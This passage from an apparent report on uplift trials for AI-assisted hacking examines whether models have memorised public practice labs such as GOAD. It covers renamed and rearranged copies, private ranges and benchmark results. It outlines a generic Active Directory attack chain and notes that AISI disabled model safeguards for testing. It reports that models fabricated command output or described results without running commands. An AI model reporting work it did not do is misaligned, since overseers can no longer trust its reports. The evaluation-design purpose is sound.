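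*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much it helps a model to know what to attack. The researchers built 12 vulnerable web systems and divided an attack into stages: listing possible weaknesses, discarding those that don't apply, choosing which to attack next, writing the attack code and correcting it. Experts worked out the right answers for each stage. GPT-4o completed 31 per cent of the attacks when it went through all the stages by itself, and 67 per cent when it was given the experts' answers up to and including the choice of what to attack but still had to produce the attack code. A model that remembers a walkthrough can get much the same information from it, and the log would not show a password appearing too early.

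A team can partly make up for this weakness by comparing the model's choices with those of people. The team picks, say, five points in the attack where several moves were reasonable, shows testers who have never seen the lab what the model had seen at each point, and asks what they would do next. If the testers pick the walkthrough's move half the time, they would follow the walkthrough through all five points in about 1 attempt in 32. A model that does so in nine runs out of ten either remembers the route or is much better than the testers. To find out which, the team would have to try the model on a lab with a different arrangement.

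### Comparing targets from before and after the training cutoff

A model cannot have memorised a solution published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The team can therefore compare the model's success on older and newer targets, dating each target by when its write-ups appeared rather than when it was released. The team might take 20 Hack The Box machines from each side of the cutoff, with the company's permission, and match them by type and users' difficulty ratings.

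A sharp fall in the success rate at the cutoff suggests memorisation, but the newer machines may just be harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps separate the two explanations. If memorisation causes the fall, the second model's success rate should fall at its own, later cutoff, whereas if difficulty causes it, both models should do worse from the same date.

With 20 machines on each side and success rates around one half, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 44 percentage points, and would probably miss anything much smaller. Running the model many times on the same machines would not help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between machines. AI companies may also give only an approximate cutoff, or add newer material in later stages of training.

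Yang and colleagues tested nine models with knowledge cutoffs ranging from September 2021 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to March 2025 (Alibaba's Qwen-Plus). They compared each model's performance on vulnerabilities made public before its cutoff with its performance on those made public later. They found no consistent advantage for the older vulnerabilities across the stages of an attack, and concluded that exposure to public information about them had only a limited effect.

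Their results for the separate stages are less reassuring. All nine models were better at listing the older weaknesses, scoring about 0.2 higher on average than for the newer group on a 0-to-1 scale of overlap with the experts' list. But all nine were much worse at writing attack code for the older group. On average, about 4 per cent of their attacks on it worked, against 53 per cent for the newer group.

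Neither difference is strong evidence about memory, because the groups differ in more than age. The newer group also includes, regardless of age, all 83 weaknesses with no entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, many of which are problems such as weak passwords and faulty settings. For Qwen-Plus, the newer group has 94 weaknesses, so only 11 can be catalogued vulnerabilities that became public after the model's cutoff. The comparison is therefore mostly between catalogued and uncatalogued weaknesses. The models listed weaknesses by searching in this experiment, which makes catalogued ones easier to find, while uncatalogued ones may be easier to exploit.

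Even with a cleaner comparison of this kind, a trial team could not tell whether a model knows a lab. Yang and colleagues customised the 12 systems themselves and kept the answers private before the evaluation, so the models could not have learned the solutions. The models could have learned about the vulnerabilities, but that is technique knowledge.

A comparison of Hack The Box machines does involve published solutions, but it gives only an average over many targets. A model might remember GOAD in detail and not remember half of the older machines at all. GOAD has no equally well-known counterpart from after the model's training cutoff, so this test cannot show whether the model already knows GOAD.

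### Comparing targets with and without published solutions

A related test uses only targets from before the cutoff and compares those that have published solutions with those that do not. The team first has to find out which targets have solutions online by searching for each target's name, its flag and any unusual text in it. Part of this can be automated. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a cryptography benchmark, took ten web search results for each of its 135 multiple-choice questions and measured how many short word sequences the questions shared with them. Most questions had no overlap, and only 12 had more than 30 per cent. This is a quick way to sort a large collection of targets, though it measures only whether a text is available online and not whether a model remembers it.

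The benchmark also has 150 hacking challenges, in which the model has to break a faulty piece of encryption to recover a flag. The researchers gave 17 models three attempts at each challenge and compared their results on the 85 that had official solutions online with their results on the other 65. All 17 solved a smaller share of the challenges with official solutions, although memorising those solutions would be expected to raise their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, solved 47 per cent of the challenges with official solutions and 68 per cent of those without. DeepSeek-V3 had the smallest gap, solving nine of the 85 and nine of the 65. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the models' scores.

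This is evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. A published solution is unlikely to make a challenge harder for a model, so the 85 challenges were probably harder to begin with. Gemini's 21-point gap could mean that they were 21 points harder and the solutions didn't help, or equally that they were 31 points harder and the solutions added 10. Seeing the same pattern in all 17 models doesn't settle this, because they all attempted the same challenges and the difference in difficulty would affect them all.

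Human results could help to separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues had contest scoreboards for 100 of the challenges and used them to calculate how often the top ten participants succeeded. Splitting those results by whether an official solution exists would show how much harder the 85 challenges were for people during the contest, before the solutions came out. A similar gap among people would support the researchers' conclusion, but if people did equally well on both groups, the models' lower scores would still need an explanation.

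Some of the 65 challenges may also have unofficial write-ups, which the comparison did not count. If models learned from write-ups in both groups, the difference between the groups would understate the effect. A trial team using this test should count every solution it can find, official or not, and match the targets for difficulty.

### Running the model on the original and a renamed copy

The best test for a particular lab is to run the model alone on the original and on a renamed copy, which has new names and passwords but the same weaknesses and attack chains. The team starts each run with a clean lab and a fresh conversation, and alternates between the two versions so that any change in the model during the test affects both equally. If the model does better on the original by more than chance would explain, it is probably using names and passwords it remembers. The size of the difference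 estimates how much remembering them helps.

The team needs far fewer runs to detect a large difference than a small one. The calculation is the same as for two arms of people, so an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point drop around a success rate of 30 per cent again takes about 330 runs on each version.

| Success on the original | Success on the renamed copy | Runs needed on each version |
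|---|---|---|
| 35% | 25% | about 330 |
| 95% | 85% | about 140 |
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 90% | 30% | about 12 |

Six hundred and sixty runs are much easier to arrange than a trial with 660 people, but they can still be expensive. In dos Santos's study, an attack on the full GOAD by Claude Opus 4.8, without any special software around the model, cost $148.60, so 660 runs would cost about $98,000. Smaller targets are much cheaper. The agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested solved a whole set of challenges for less than $20, so 660 passes would cost less than $13,200.

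A team could sensibly begin with a dozen runs on each version and continue only if the result is unclear. A dozen would probably be enough to reveal a model that has memorised most of the solution. The team should decide in advance when it will check the results and what difference will make it stop. Otherwise, repeated checks make it more likely to mistake chance variation for a real difference.

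When the model almost always succeeds, the team can instead count the commands or minutes it takes to get its first working password. If remembering the lab shifts that figure by half a standard deviation, about 63 runs on each version would be enough to detect the shift.

Repeated runs of one attack chain may all end the same way. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models 16 attempts at each of 200 challenges from student hacking contests. Kimi-K2.5, the most successful of the four, solved 30.4 per cent of the challenges on an average attempt and 39.6 per cent at least once in 16 attempts. It therefore solved some challenges nearly every time and most never. A team that runs one attack chain 330 times on each version may get success rates close to 0 or 100 per cent on both, and learn little. Spreading the runs over several attack chains reduces this risk.

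These results are also modest evidence against wholesale memorisation of working solutions. The contests took place between 2017 and 2023, well before any of the four models was released, yet each model failed all 16 attempts on 60 to 80 per cent of the challenges.

Fan and colleagues mainly studied an agent that learns during the test. After each failed attempt, their system diagnoses what went wrong, rewrites the agent's instructions and tools for that target, and tries again. Given up to 16 attempts, its average solve rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than that of the unchanged agent given 16 separate attempts. A team must therefore prevent the model from keeping notes between runs. If the model learns the attack chain on either the original or the renamed copy and then uses it on the other, its results on the two versions will be more similar than they should be.

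The renamed copy may also be harder by accident, for example because a new password is missing from the cracking program's password list. The model would then do worse on the copy even if the original was not in its training data. A good check is to test both versions with an older model whose training data cannot include the lab. That model should do equally well on each version if they are equally hard.

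This test cannot detect memory of the order of steps, because the order is the same in both versions. If the model does equally well on both versions, it may still be following the walkthrough.

### Recent models on GOAD

A study that dos Santos released in October 2026 seems at first to suggest that the models of 2026 remember GOAD no better than o1 and GPT-4o did, contrary to what one might expect. It tests NeuroSploit, a program that gives a model written instructions for each kind of Active Directory attack, chooses among them based on what the model has found, and checks the model's claims against the output of its commands. For comparison, three Claude Opus models attacked GOAD without NeuroSploit. They had the same hacking tools, a working login, and a prompt that named the lab and described its layout. The study measured coverage, meaning how many of 14 kinds of attack the model carried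 out successfully.

| Model | Coverage when prompted directly | Coverage with NeuroSploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 100% |

The attacks that the directly prompted models left out are better evidence of whether they knew the lab than their scores are. They never attacked the service that issues digital certificates or abused the trust between the two forests in any run, although GOAD has deliberate weaknesses in both. The project's website outlines the lab's weaknesses, so a model that remembered GOAD well should have known that these were worth trying. Dos Santos's explanation is that such techniques appear less often in training data than the simpler ones the models used.

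The study does not control for contamination. It does not test the models on a renamed copy of the lab or ask them about the lab without giving them access to it, and dos Santos does not list contamination as a limitation. Coverage is also a poor measure of memory because it rewards variety, so a model that remembered only one complete route to administrator rights would get a low score. The directly prompted models show no sign of having remembered such a route, though. Opus 4.8 took more than 400 minutes to take over all three domains, and Opus 4.6 did not manage it within the eight-hour limit.

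In 39 cases the directly prompted models reported command output that was not real, and in 14 of these they described what a command would produce without running it. The study classifies all 39 as hallucinations. Because GOAD has so many published walkthroughs, the models could instead have recalled some of this output from their training data. Comparing the reported users, passwords and settings with GOAD's real ones would have tested this, but the study reports no such comparison.

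The figures may also be unreliable. The author built NeuroSploit and so has an interest in a weak baseline. The paper gives the number of direct runs per model as three in one place and nine in another. It tests NeuroSploit only on GOAD, so some of the improvement may come from instructions that happen to suit this lab, which would be a kind of contamination in the software around the model. The low direct scores are worth knowing, but someone else should repeat them before a trial team relies on them.

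### Why the findings differ

Part of the explanation is probably that newer models are better at finding and using solutions. CAISI caught only o3 and GPT-5 solving Cybench tasks with solutions from the web, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than o3. The cases that theartificialq described involved models from 2026, whereas Happe and Cito's negative result came from models released in 2024. A team therefore cannot rely on a negative result from an earlier model.

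But the model's age cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised a Hack The Box machine while Opus models from the same company and year did badly on GOAD. The kind of task probably matters at least as much. A typical Hack The Box machine is a single computer with one intended way in, so its walkthroughs largely agree, and a model that remembers a few steps has most of the solution. GOAD has five machines and dozens of weaknesses, and no single walkthrough path covers them all, so a model may remember fragments and still have most of the work to do. In the cryptography challenges, remembering the general idea may not be enough either, because the model still has to write a program that recovers the flag.

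If this is right, memorisation is most dangerous on short, popular targets with a single solution. These targets also suit trials because participants can finish them in an hour or two. GOAD may be less risky than its fame suggests, but the published evidence is too limited for an organiser to assume so.

Happe and Cito looked for models using information before they had found it in the lab, Wang and colleagues compared scores on challenges with and without official solutions, and Yang and colleagues studied exposure to public vulnerabilities. None of them tested whether a model had memorised the order of steps in a particular lab. Happe and Cito's search would miss a model that follows a memorised walkthrough in a plausible order and collects each password before using it. Since choosing the right next step can more than double a model's success, the lack of a test for memorised steps is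 the largest gap in the evidence against contamination.

A team with only a few days should ask the model about the lab, including some questions that show it the opening scan, and then read about twenty logged runs. If either check is clearly positive, several hundred runs on a renamed copy would add little, because the team already knows not to use the lab unaltered. If both are negative, it is still worth doing a dozen runs each on the original and the renamed copy, and the team should treat whether the model remembers the route as an open question.

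## Changing a public lab so that memorized solutions fail

If a model has memorized a lab's solutions, the easiest remedy is to alter the lab. The organisers still benefit from the original design work and from years of use by other people, but they need the lab's build recipe. GOAD's is public. Happe and Cito point out that commercial platforms such as Hack The Box do not publish theirs, so outsiders cannot rebuild those machines with different contents. Running an unaltered lab on a private server does not solve the problem. The penetration-testing agent in *PentestJudge* (2025) attacked a "privately-hosted" GOAD whose design and solutions were still the public ones.

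### New names, addresses and passwords

The easiest change is to replace everything a reader could copy from a walkthrough: the names of users, machines, domains and files, the passwords, the flags and the network addresses. Dos Santos attacked a GOAD lab whose five machines had addresses ending in 10, 11, 12, 22 and 23. A model that has seen those endings in a walkthrough could identify each machine before scanning anything.

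In the renamed copy, remembered passwords fail, and a web search for a user name no longer leads to a solution. But the network's layout is unchanged and may be enough to identify the lab. Few practice networks have five Windows servers in two forests and three domains, so a model, or a participant who has trained on GOAD, may well recognise it despite the new names.

Happe and Cito propose giving every copy of a benchmark its own user names, machine names, passwords and file paths. They also recommend adding canary strings to both the benchmark and its documentation. These unique markers help reveal whether a text was in a model's training data. *VAST* (2026), a system that builds test environments from known vulnerabilities, draws new identifiers each time an environment is reset. It never reuses an identifier for the same environment, and it rejects any on a list of forbidden values. A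 trial team could use such a list to keep out the original lab's names.

Separate identifiers also stop participants from passing passwords to one another. But the new passwords have to be as easy to crack as the old ones. If some copies turn out harder than others, the organisers should use the same set of copies in both arms.

### DreadGOAD

*DreadGOAD* automates the renaming. Dreadnode, a company that makes tools for testing and training AI hacking agents, built it by adding a "variant generator" and other features to GOAD's code. One command produces a copy of a lab with random names and the same attack paths.

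The documentation calls these copies "graph-isomorphic". A graph is a set of points joined by lines. Here the points are the lab's users, groups and machines, and each line is a relationship that an attacker can use, such as "can read the password of" or "is an administrator on". Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. In dos Santos's GOAD, for instance, the user jon.snow had full control over the group of domain administrators. In a generated copy, a user with another name has the same control over the corresponding group, and the other relationships are also unchanged.

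DreadGOAD is well suited to comparing a model's results on the original lab and a renamed copy, because only the names are meant to differ.

### What a model still gains in a renamed copy

According to dos Santos, taking over a whole group of domains typically requires three to seven techniques in sequence, each supplying the password or permission that the next one needs. The table follows a five-step chain. The accounts, script and server in its first three steps come from *NodeZero® vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025), which describes an attack on GOAD by a commercial automated penetration testing program. The last two steps are invented.

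| Step in the original | What no longer works in the copy | What a model that knows the original still gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the users' description fields and find samwell.tarly's password | The user name and password | It looks in the description fields first |
| 2. Log in as that user and find jeor.mormont's password in a script in SYSVOL, a folder that all the domain's users can read | The user name, password and file name | It goes straight to the scripts in SYSVOL and ignores the other shared folders |
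| 3. Log in to the server castelblack, where jeor.mormont is an administrator | The server's name and address | It tries the new account on the ordinary servers, not on the domain controller, the machine that manages the domain's accounts |
| 4. Extract a domain administrator's password data from castelblack's memory | The administrator's name | It expects an administrator to be logged in there, and it remembers which program and settings to use |
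| 5. Log in to the domain controller with that data | The controller's name and address | It uses the data as they are and spends no time trying to crack them |

The order of steps, the tools and the dead ends to avoid all carry over to a renamed copy of the lab. Suppose each of five steps offers an attacker four reasonable moves, of which only one works, and each move takes 15 minutes to try. Someone who tries them in random order needs two and a half attempts on average, or 37.5 minutes a step and a little over three hours in total. A model that remembers the order makes the right move each time and finishes the renamed copy in 75 minutes. On the original, it could also start at step 3 with jeor.mormont's remembered password and finish in 45. Memory saves about 142 minutes on the original and 112 on the copy, so nearly four fifths of the advantage remains after renaming. In a two-hour trial,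 the remaining advantage could determine whether the participant finishes.

Some of this is knowledge of technique, since an experienced tester would also look in SYSVOL early. The figures exaggerate the gain for experts because they are based on the assumption that someone without the walkthrough has no idea which move is best.

### Removing shortcuts

The team can also remove weaknesses, usually by installing security updates or turning off insecure services, so that any memorized solution that depends on those weaknesses fails. This is particularly useful against short solutions, such as a published exploit that gives control of a server in one step.

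In a lab with as many weaknesses as GOAD, however, an attacker can usually find another route. Sunkavally's GOAD had every machine fully updated, so attacks on known software flaws were impossible. It also lacked some old network protocols that attackers commonly abuse. The program still took over the whole network in just over 14 minutes. This is the vendor's own account, but it suggests that removing a few weaknesses may achieve little.

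It is also hard to know which attack paths remain in a changed lab. Happe and Cito found no authoritative list of GOAD's weaknesses and attack paths, and the partial documentation suggests dozens of paths. They had a similar problem in earlier work with lin.security, a practice machine with several weaknesses, because the models always took the same easy route. They replaced it with a set of machines that each had one class of weakness. A trial team could likewise start with a lab that has no deliberate weaknesses and add only those needed for the chosen attack chains, instead of starting with all of them and trying to find every shortcut.

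### Rearranging the attack chains

The team has to change how the points of the graph connect, as well as relabel them, to make the remembered order fail. In the five-step example, the first password could be in a script instead of a description field, the second could be in a database, and the useful administrator could be logged in to a different server. The walkthroughs would still cover each technique, but not in that order.

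Knowledge of techniques is most of what remains useful after the lab is rearranged, along with a rough list of the weaknesses the lab is likely to contain. The list can be a real advantage, because a model that recognises GOAD could try only the thirty or so techniques named in GOAD's launch post. Dropping some of those techniques from the rearranged lab makes the list less reliable.

Rearranging a lab without renaming it can make the trial understate the uplift. A model that sees sevenkingdoms.local may follow the old route and keep trying it after it has failed, and so do worse than it would on an unfamiliar network. The team should therefore change the lab's appearance enough that neither the model nor the participants mistake it for the original.

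### New weaknesses, decoys and defenders

Adding new weaknesses to the lab also makes a memorized list of steps fail, because no walkthrough of the original covers the steps needed to exploit them. Only general knowledge of techniques helps with those steps. This change takes the most work, since someone has to design each weakness and make sure it doesn't open an unintended way in.

Decoys, such as a worthless password or an account with no useful permissions, are easier to add but may do very little. *Optional Traps* (2026) placed decoys beside a real weakness in a small web service. In both sessions with decoys, the AI agent found the real leaked key and reached its goal in six requests without touching a decoy. These were single runs with a small model, but they show that an attacker who finds the real route early never encounters the decoys. The researchers' next design replaced the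 leaked key with a decoy.

Organisers who rearrange a lab could leave a worthless password where the walkthrough has a real one. A model that remembers the walkthrough would waste time on it, but so would a competent tester who looked there for good reasons. The organisers therefore need to measure how much the decoys hinder participants. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) ran a similar test on AI agents, giving them the same programs with and without five false leads. It recorded how many real vulnerabilities the agents found and how much of their output dealt with the false leads. A pilot could similarly record how much time participants spend on the decoys.

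Adding an active defender is a much bigger change. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*) had AI agents attack networks while other AI agents repaired weaknesses and responded to intrusions. On one 6-machine and one 30-machine network, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defence. A defender can make a memorized solution fail by fixing the weakness it depends on, but this also stops attackers who would have found that weakness themselves. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show whether attackers relied on memory. A trial on such a network measures how much AI helps against a defended target, which is not what GOAD was set up to test.

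### Measured effects of altering security tasks

*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerable Rust code, provides the clearest evidence that alteration can remove the benefit of memory. The researchers deliberately trained three models on the benchmark, which inflated their scores for locating the vulnerable lines. Altering the code then removed up to 71.2 points of that inflation. But the contaminated Qwen models remained accurate at the easier task of judging whether the code was vulnerable at all. They may still have recognised the programs, as a model might recognise a renamed GOAD.

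The results are harder to interpret when nobody knows what the models have memorised. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied contest challenges in which the solver has to work out how a compiled program behaves. They renamed the challenges each model had solved, or reworded their descriptions, and ran the model again. On picoCTF, a contest for students, success fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, a harder collection, it fell by 7.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by as much as 30 for GPT-5.

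Yet picoCTF showed clearer signs of memorisation. Given only the descriptions, Opus 4.7 recited 7.4 per cent of picoCTF flags exactly, while no model recited a complete NYU-CTF flag. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the researchers chose challenges that models had already solved in a single attempt, and models often solve hard challenges partly by luck. If GPT-5 had a 70 per cent chance of solving each challenge it had solved before, its expected success rate on a second attempt would be 30 percentage points lower, even if the challenges were unchanged. A team that compares two versions of a lab should therefore include the attack chains on which the model failed.

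Altering a task can also lower scores simply by making it longer. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) altered 16 contest challenges written in Python and ran each version 65 times across 13 model configurations.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
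| Renamed, with the same additions | 55.7% |
| Scrambled and compressed by a separate program | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference, but the models may still have remembered some solutions. The researchers had chosen challenges that strong models could already solve, and a model that can solve a challenge without a memorized solution loses little when that solution stops working.

The large drops came mostly from extra work. With the useless code added, the models used their tools about twice as often, and nearly 98 per cent of all failures in the study came from reaching the limit on how much text a model could process. A trial team that saw only the fall from 98.0 to 55.7 per cent might have wrongly attributed most of it to memorisation.

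Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for Active Directory, which would compare a model's success on GOAD with its success on a renamed or rearranged version. Dreadnode gives no results for models on its generated copies. The four-fifths figure in the worked example is therefore an illustration, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

### Checking an altered lab

A small change can break an attack chain without any visible error. If someone changes jeor.mormont's password but not the script that contains it, step 2 produces a password that fails. Some attacks also depend on background traffic from GOAD's simulated users. If someone renames these users' accounts but the programs that generate the traffic still log in under the old names, an attacker can wait for hours and see nothing.

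Broken chains also distort the measured uplift. Suppose one copy in five is broken and impossible to solve, and both arms receive the same proportion of these copies. Success rates of 20 and 35 per cent would fall to 16 and 28 per cent, reducing the measured uplift from 15 percentage points to 12. If every copy were broken, the measured uplift would be zero however useful the model was.

Checking the settings is a good start. After building GOAD, dos Santos used the project's checklist to confirm that the planted weaknesses were active, and DreadGOAD has commands that test the machines, the trusts between domains and the weaknesses. But the attack chain can fail even when every weakness is present, for example because a firewall blocks the route between two servers.

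Honarvar and colleagues used a stronger check, running each challenge's reference solution on every altered version. They left out some challenges because the supplied solution had a bug or was not a program. The equivalent for a lab is a script that carries out the whole attack chain from the participant's starting point, using each copy's names and passwords. The team should run it several times, because some real attacks work only part of the time and may crash the target. A tester who hasn't seen the design should then look for unintended ways in. These test attacks change the lab, so the team has to rebuild each copy afterwards, as Happe and Cito recommend after every run on GOAD.

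Another common problem is that names from the original lab can survive in scripts, certificates, log files and the command history from the build. A single name may be enough for a model to recognise the lab. The team should search every disk for all the original names, including in the encoding that Windows uses for much of its text, which a simple search can miss. The team can then show the model the output of an opening scan and ask which lab it comes from.

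The build process can leave shortcuts as well as clues. Ludus' *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* gives the rules for DRACARYS, another lab by GOAD's author. Players may not use the vagrant account, which is left over from the software that builds the machines, or read the passwords and flags in the recipe files. Such rules may be enough for people practising for their own benefit, but in a trial it is safer to disable the account and keep the recipe where neither the participants nor the model can reach it.

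Old records of how long people took no longer apply once the chains are modified, so the team needs a new pilot. Even renaming can change the difficulty, since an account called backup-admin attracts more attention than one named after a character in a novel.

Finally, models can learn from a public generator. Anyone can run DreadGOAD, so an AI company could train a model on hundreds of the copies it generates. The names would differ in every copy while the graph stayed the same, so the training would reward the model for learning the graph. Some companies already produce practice networks for training. Dreadnode's *Worlds*, for example, generates artificial networks and sample attack paths through them that developers can use as training data. Keeping the names in a generated copy secret prevents a model from memorizing those names, but the model could still learn the graph from other copies.

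### When an altered lab is enough

A renamed copy of a public lab can be used to test a model's recall. It is also good enough for a pilot that tries out the instructions, the time limit and the recording of commands, because nobody will report an uplift figure from the pilot.

It can also work for a full trial if instance knowledge is the only concern and knowing the order of steps helps little. In one such design, which tests single techniques, the organisers give every participant a working login and the name of a server, and ask them to become an administrator on it by a specified method. There is no sequence of steps to remember, so the model can help only with knowledge of the technique.

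A trial that scores people on a complete attack chain needs at least a rearranged lab, because choosing the next step is a large part of what it measures. The rearranged lab needs new solution scripts, a new search for shortcuts and a new pilot. Reusing the public lab then saves the organisers little more than the installation work, so designing the whole network themselves may be worthwhile.

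## Building or borrowing an unpublished range

A trial that scores people on a whole attack chain usually needs a private range if its uplift figure will be used to make decisions. A private range is a practice network whose design and solutions have not been published. Neither arm can find a walkthrough for it, so the organisers can allow web access and don't have to guess how much of the solution was in the model's training data. But someone has to build the range and prove that it works. Organisers can do this themselves, hire a security company, assemble a range with software, or take new challenges from a hacking contest.

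### The UK AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that often tests AI models before their release, has commissioned both single challenges and whole networks. Ghanem (2025) writes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute ordered its first custom challenges before it started adapting public ones, because it had a clearer idea than contest organisers of the risks it wanted to study. Solutions to the public challenges were "effectively leaked online", but the challenges were still useful because hundreds of contestants had already attempted them. Their results gave the institute a free human baseline, a record of how well people do on the same task. The institute had to find people to attempt its own challenges.

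The move to networks was partly for secrecy and partly for realism. A typical contest challenge runs on a few Linux servers that can all reach one another, so a single scan finds every target. It rarely has false trails or any monitoring to avoid. In a real intrusion, much of the work is exploring the network and going back to an earlier machine with something found on a later one. Ghanem argues that this work is too boring for a contest but very informative about how models compare with people.

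AISI found no existing range that suited it. Some were built to test older kinds of AI. Others were built to train security staff, and these tended to demonstrate one weakness at a time and offer few ways to go wrong. Ghanem suspects that better ranges are scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

Training ranges may suit an uplift trial better than they suited AISI, since they are made for people and a person can often finish one in a day. But if a range makes the next step obvious, it removes a decision the model might have helped with. And if many classes of trainees have used a range, any of those trainees could have written down the solution.

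AISI's own ranges run as virtual machines on powerful physical servers. This takes more work than the lightweight containers used for most contest challenges, but it lets designers include Windows machines, separate parts of the network with firewalls, and install realistic monitoring. A trial on Active Directory needs this kind of setup because Active Directory runs on Windows servers.

*Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, a sales page from the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in the institute's study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and also builds custom ones, but the page lists no prices. The company can host several copies of a range at once, which a trial needs if each participant is to have a separate network.

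The company whose model is on trial may already have used the same ready-made scenario, since SpecterOps has AI developers as well as governments as customers. Organisers should ask the supplier who has had access to the scenario and whether any of them used it for training. A custom scenario avoids this problem as long as the contract stops the supplier from reselling it.

### The Last Ones

AISI describes its ranges as expert-built networks with a sequence of weaknesses that starts after the attacker has gained initial access. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) scored models by the proportion of the steps they completed. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The models found out whether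 they had reached the final goal, but got no feedback on partial progress.

AISI reports that in tests during 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The Anthropic model was also the first to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With only 10 attempts each, two equally good models that complete a range about half the time would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

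AISI has published the number of steps in its range, the general type of network, and each model's progress as it uses more tokens. It has kept the range itself private, so other researchers cannot rerun the test. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists the range as not open source in its comparison of cybersecurity benchmarks, and describes it as a measurement study rather than an open benchmark.

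### Zero Energy

After a model first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for the hardest of them. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones. According to the abstract of the full report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), the network went through threat modelling, in which designers work out how an attacker might get in, and a security review of the design. A careful company would take the same steps with its own network. The designers did not deliberately plant a way in, so the range had no intended solution that anyone could leak.

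OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range in all 12 runs without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI gives the model's median cost as $168.

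Three conditions made the task easier than attacking a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models' public versions from helping with cyberattacks. No security team was watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. It is hard to say how much the error mattered, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error alone did not make the range easy.

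Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent. The model attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often it would get into a different one.

### What a model's success says about recall and uplift

Nobody had published a solution to Zero Energy, so a remembered walkthrough cannot explain these results. The models must have relied on their knowledge of hacking techniques and on what they worked out during the attack. This is strong evidence that models can break into practice networks they have not memorised.

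The same models may still use a walkthrough they have memorized. GPT-6.2 Astra might recall much of GOAD and finish sooner as a result, even if its success rate had little room to rise.

The result also does not measure uplift, because AISI tested models and not people, and uplift depends on how often people would succeed without the model. Suppose that 95 per cent of participants with GPT-6.2 Astra would get into Zero Energy. If 5 per cent of novices could do so without it, the uplift would be 90 percentage points. A team of experts with several weeks to spare might succeed 60 per cent of the time without it, which would reduce the uplift to 35 points.

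Organisers also cannot assume that people with the model would do as well as the model alone. A participant might interrupt a sound plan or reach the usage limit on an ordinary subscription. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially improve results in cybersecurity and several other fields, so a trial with a tight limit could underestimate the uplift a well-funded attacker would get. A trial with the model's safeguards switched off measures how much the model could help someone who has bypassed them, while a trial of the public version measures the help available to everyone else. Both are useful to know, and organisers should state which one they measured.

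A range that models always solve is no longer useful for ranking the strongest ones. It may still work in an uplift trial, because the control arm has no walkthrough and may find it very hard. The greater problem with borrowing a range like Zero Energy is its length. If the fastest run by a model takes more than five hours, hardly anyone in the control arm of an eight-hour trial is likely to finish. The organisers could start everyone partway through, with a working login. Scoring each step from there would show whether the model helps and at which steps.

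### New challenges from live contests

A live hacking contest provides unpublished targets without the expense of building them. The organisers write new challenges, so no walkthrough exists when the contest opens. Many people attempt the challenges at the same time under the same conditions, so their results provide a human baseline, which a private range lacks.

But a controlled trial is hard to run inside a contest. Researchers would have to randomly assign competitors to work with or without AI, and those without it would give up an advantage in an event they want to win. The university contest described at the start avoided this problem only by having no control arm. In an ordinary open contest, researchers also cannot see who is using AI on a second computer.

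The challenges are mostly separate puzzles, so they barely test whether someone can move through a company network. They may also be too easy for current models, since Sperisen and colleagues think models are close to solving nearly everything in capture-the-flag tests. And competitors publish their solutions soon after the contest. A contest can therefore be used once, to test a technique that fits into a single challenge, and repeating the study requires a new contest.

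### Ranges assembled by software

Software can now build ranges in large numbers. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with public collections of ready-to-run software packages with known security flaws. AI agents attacked each package and recorded what access the attack required and what access it gave. Of the 257 packages, 239 were usable. Another program then joined packages into chains of three, checking that each attack gave the intruder the access the next one required. For example, a flaw that only lets someone read files cannot lead to an attack that requires running commands.

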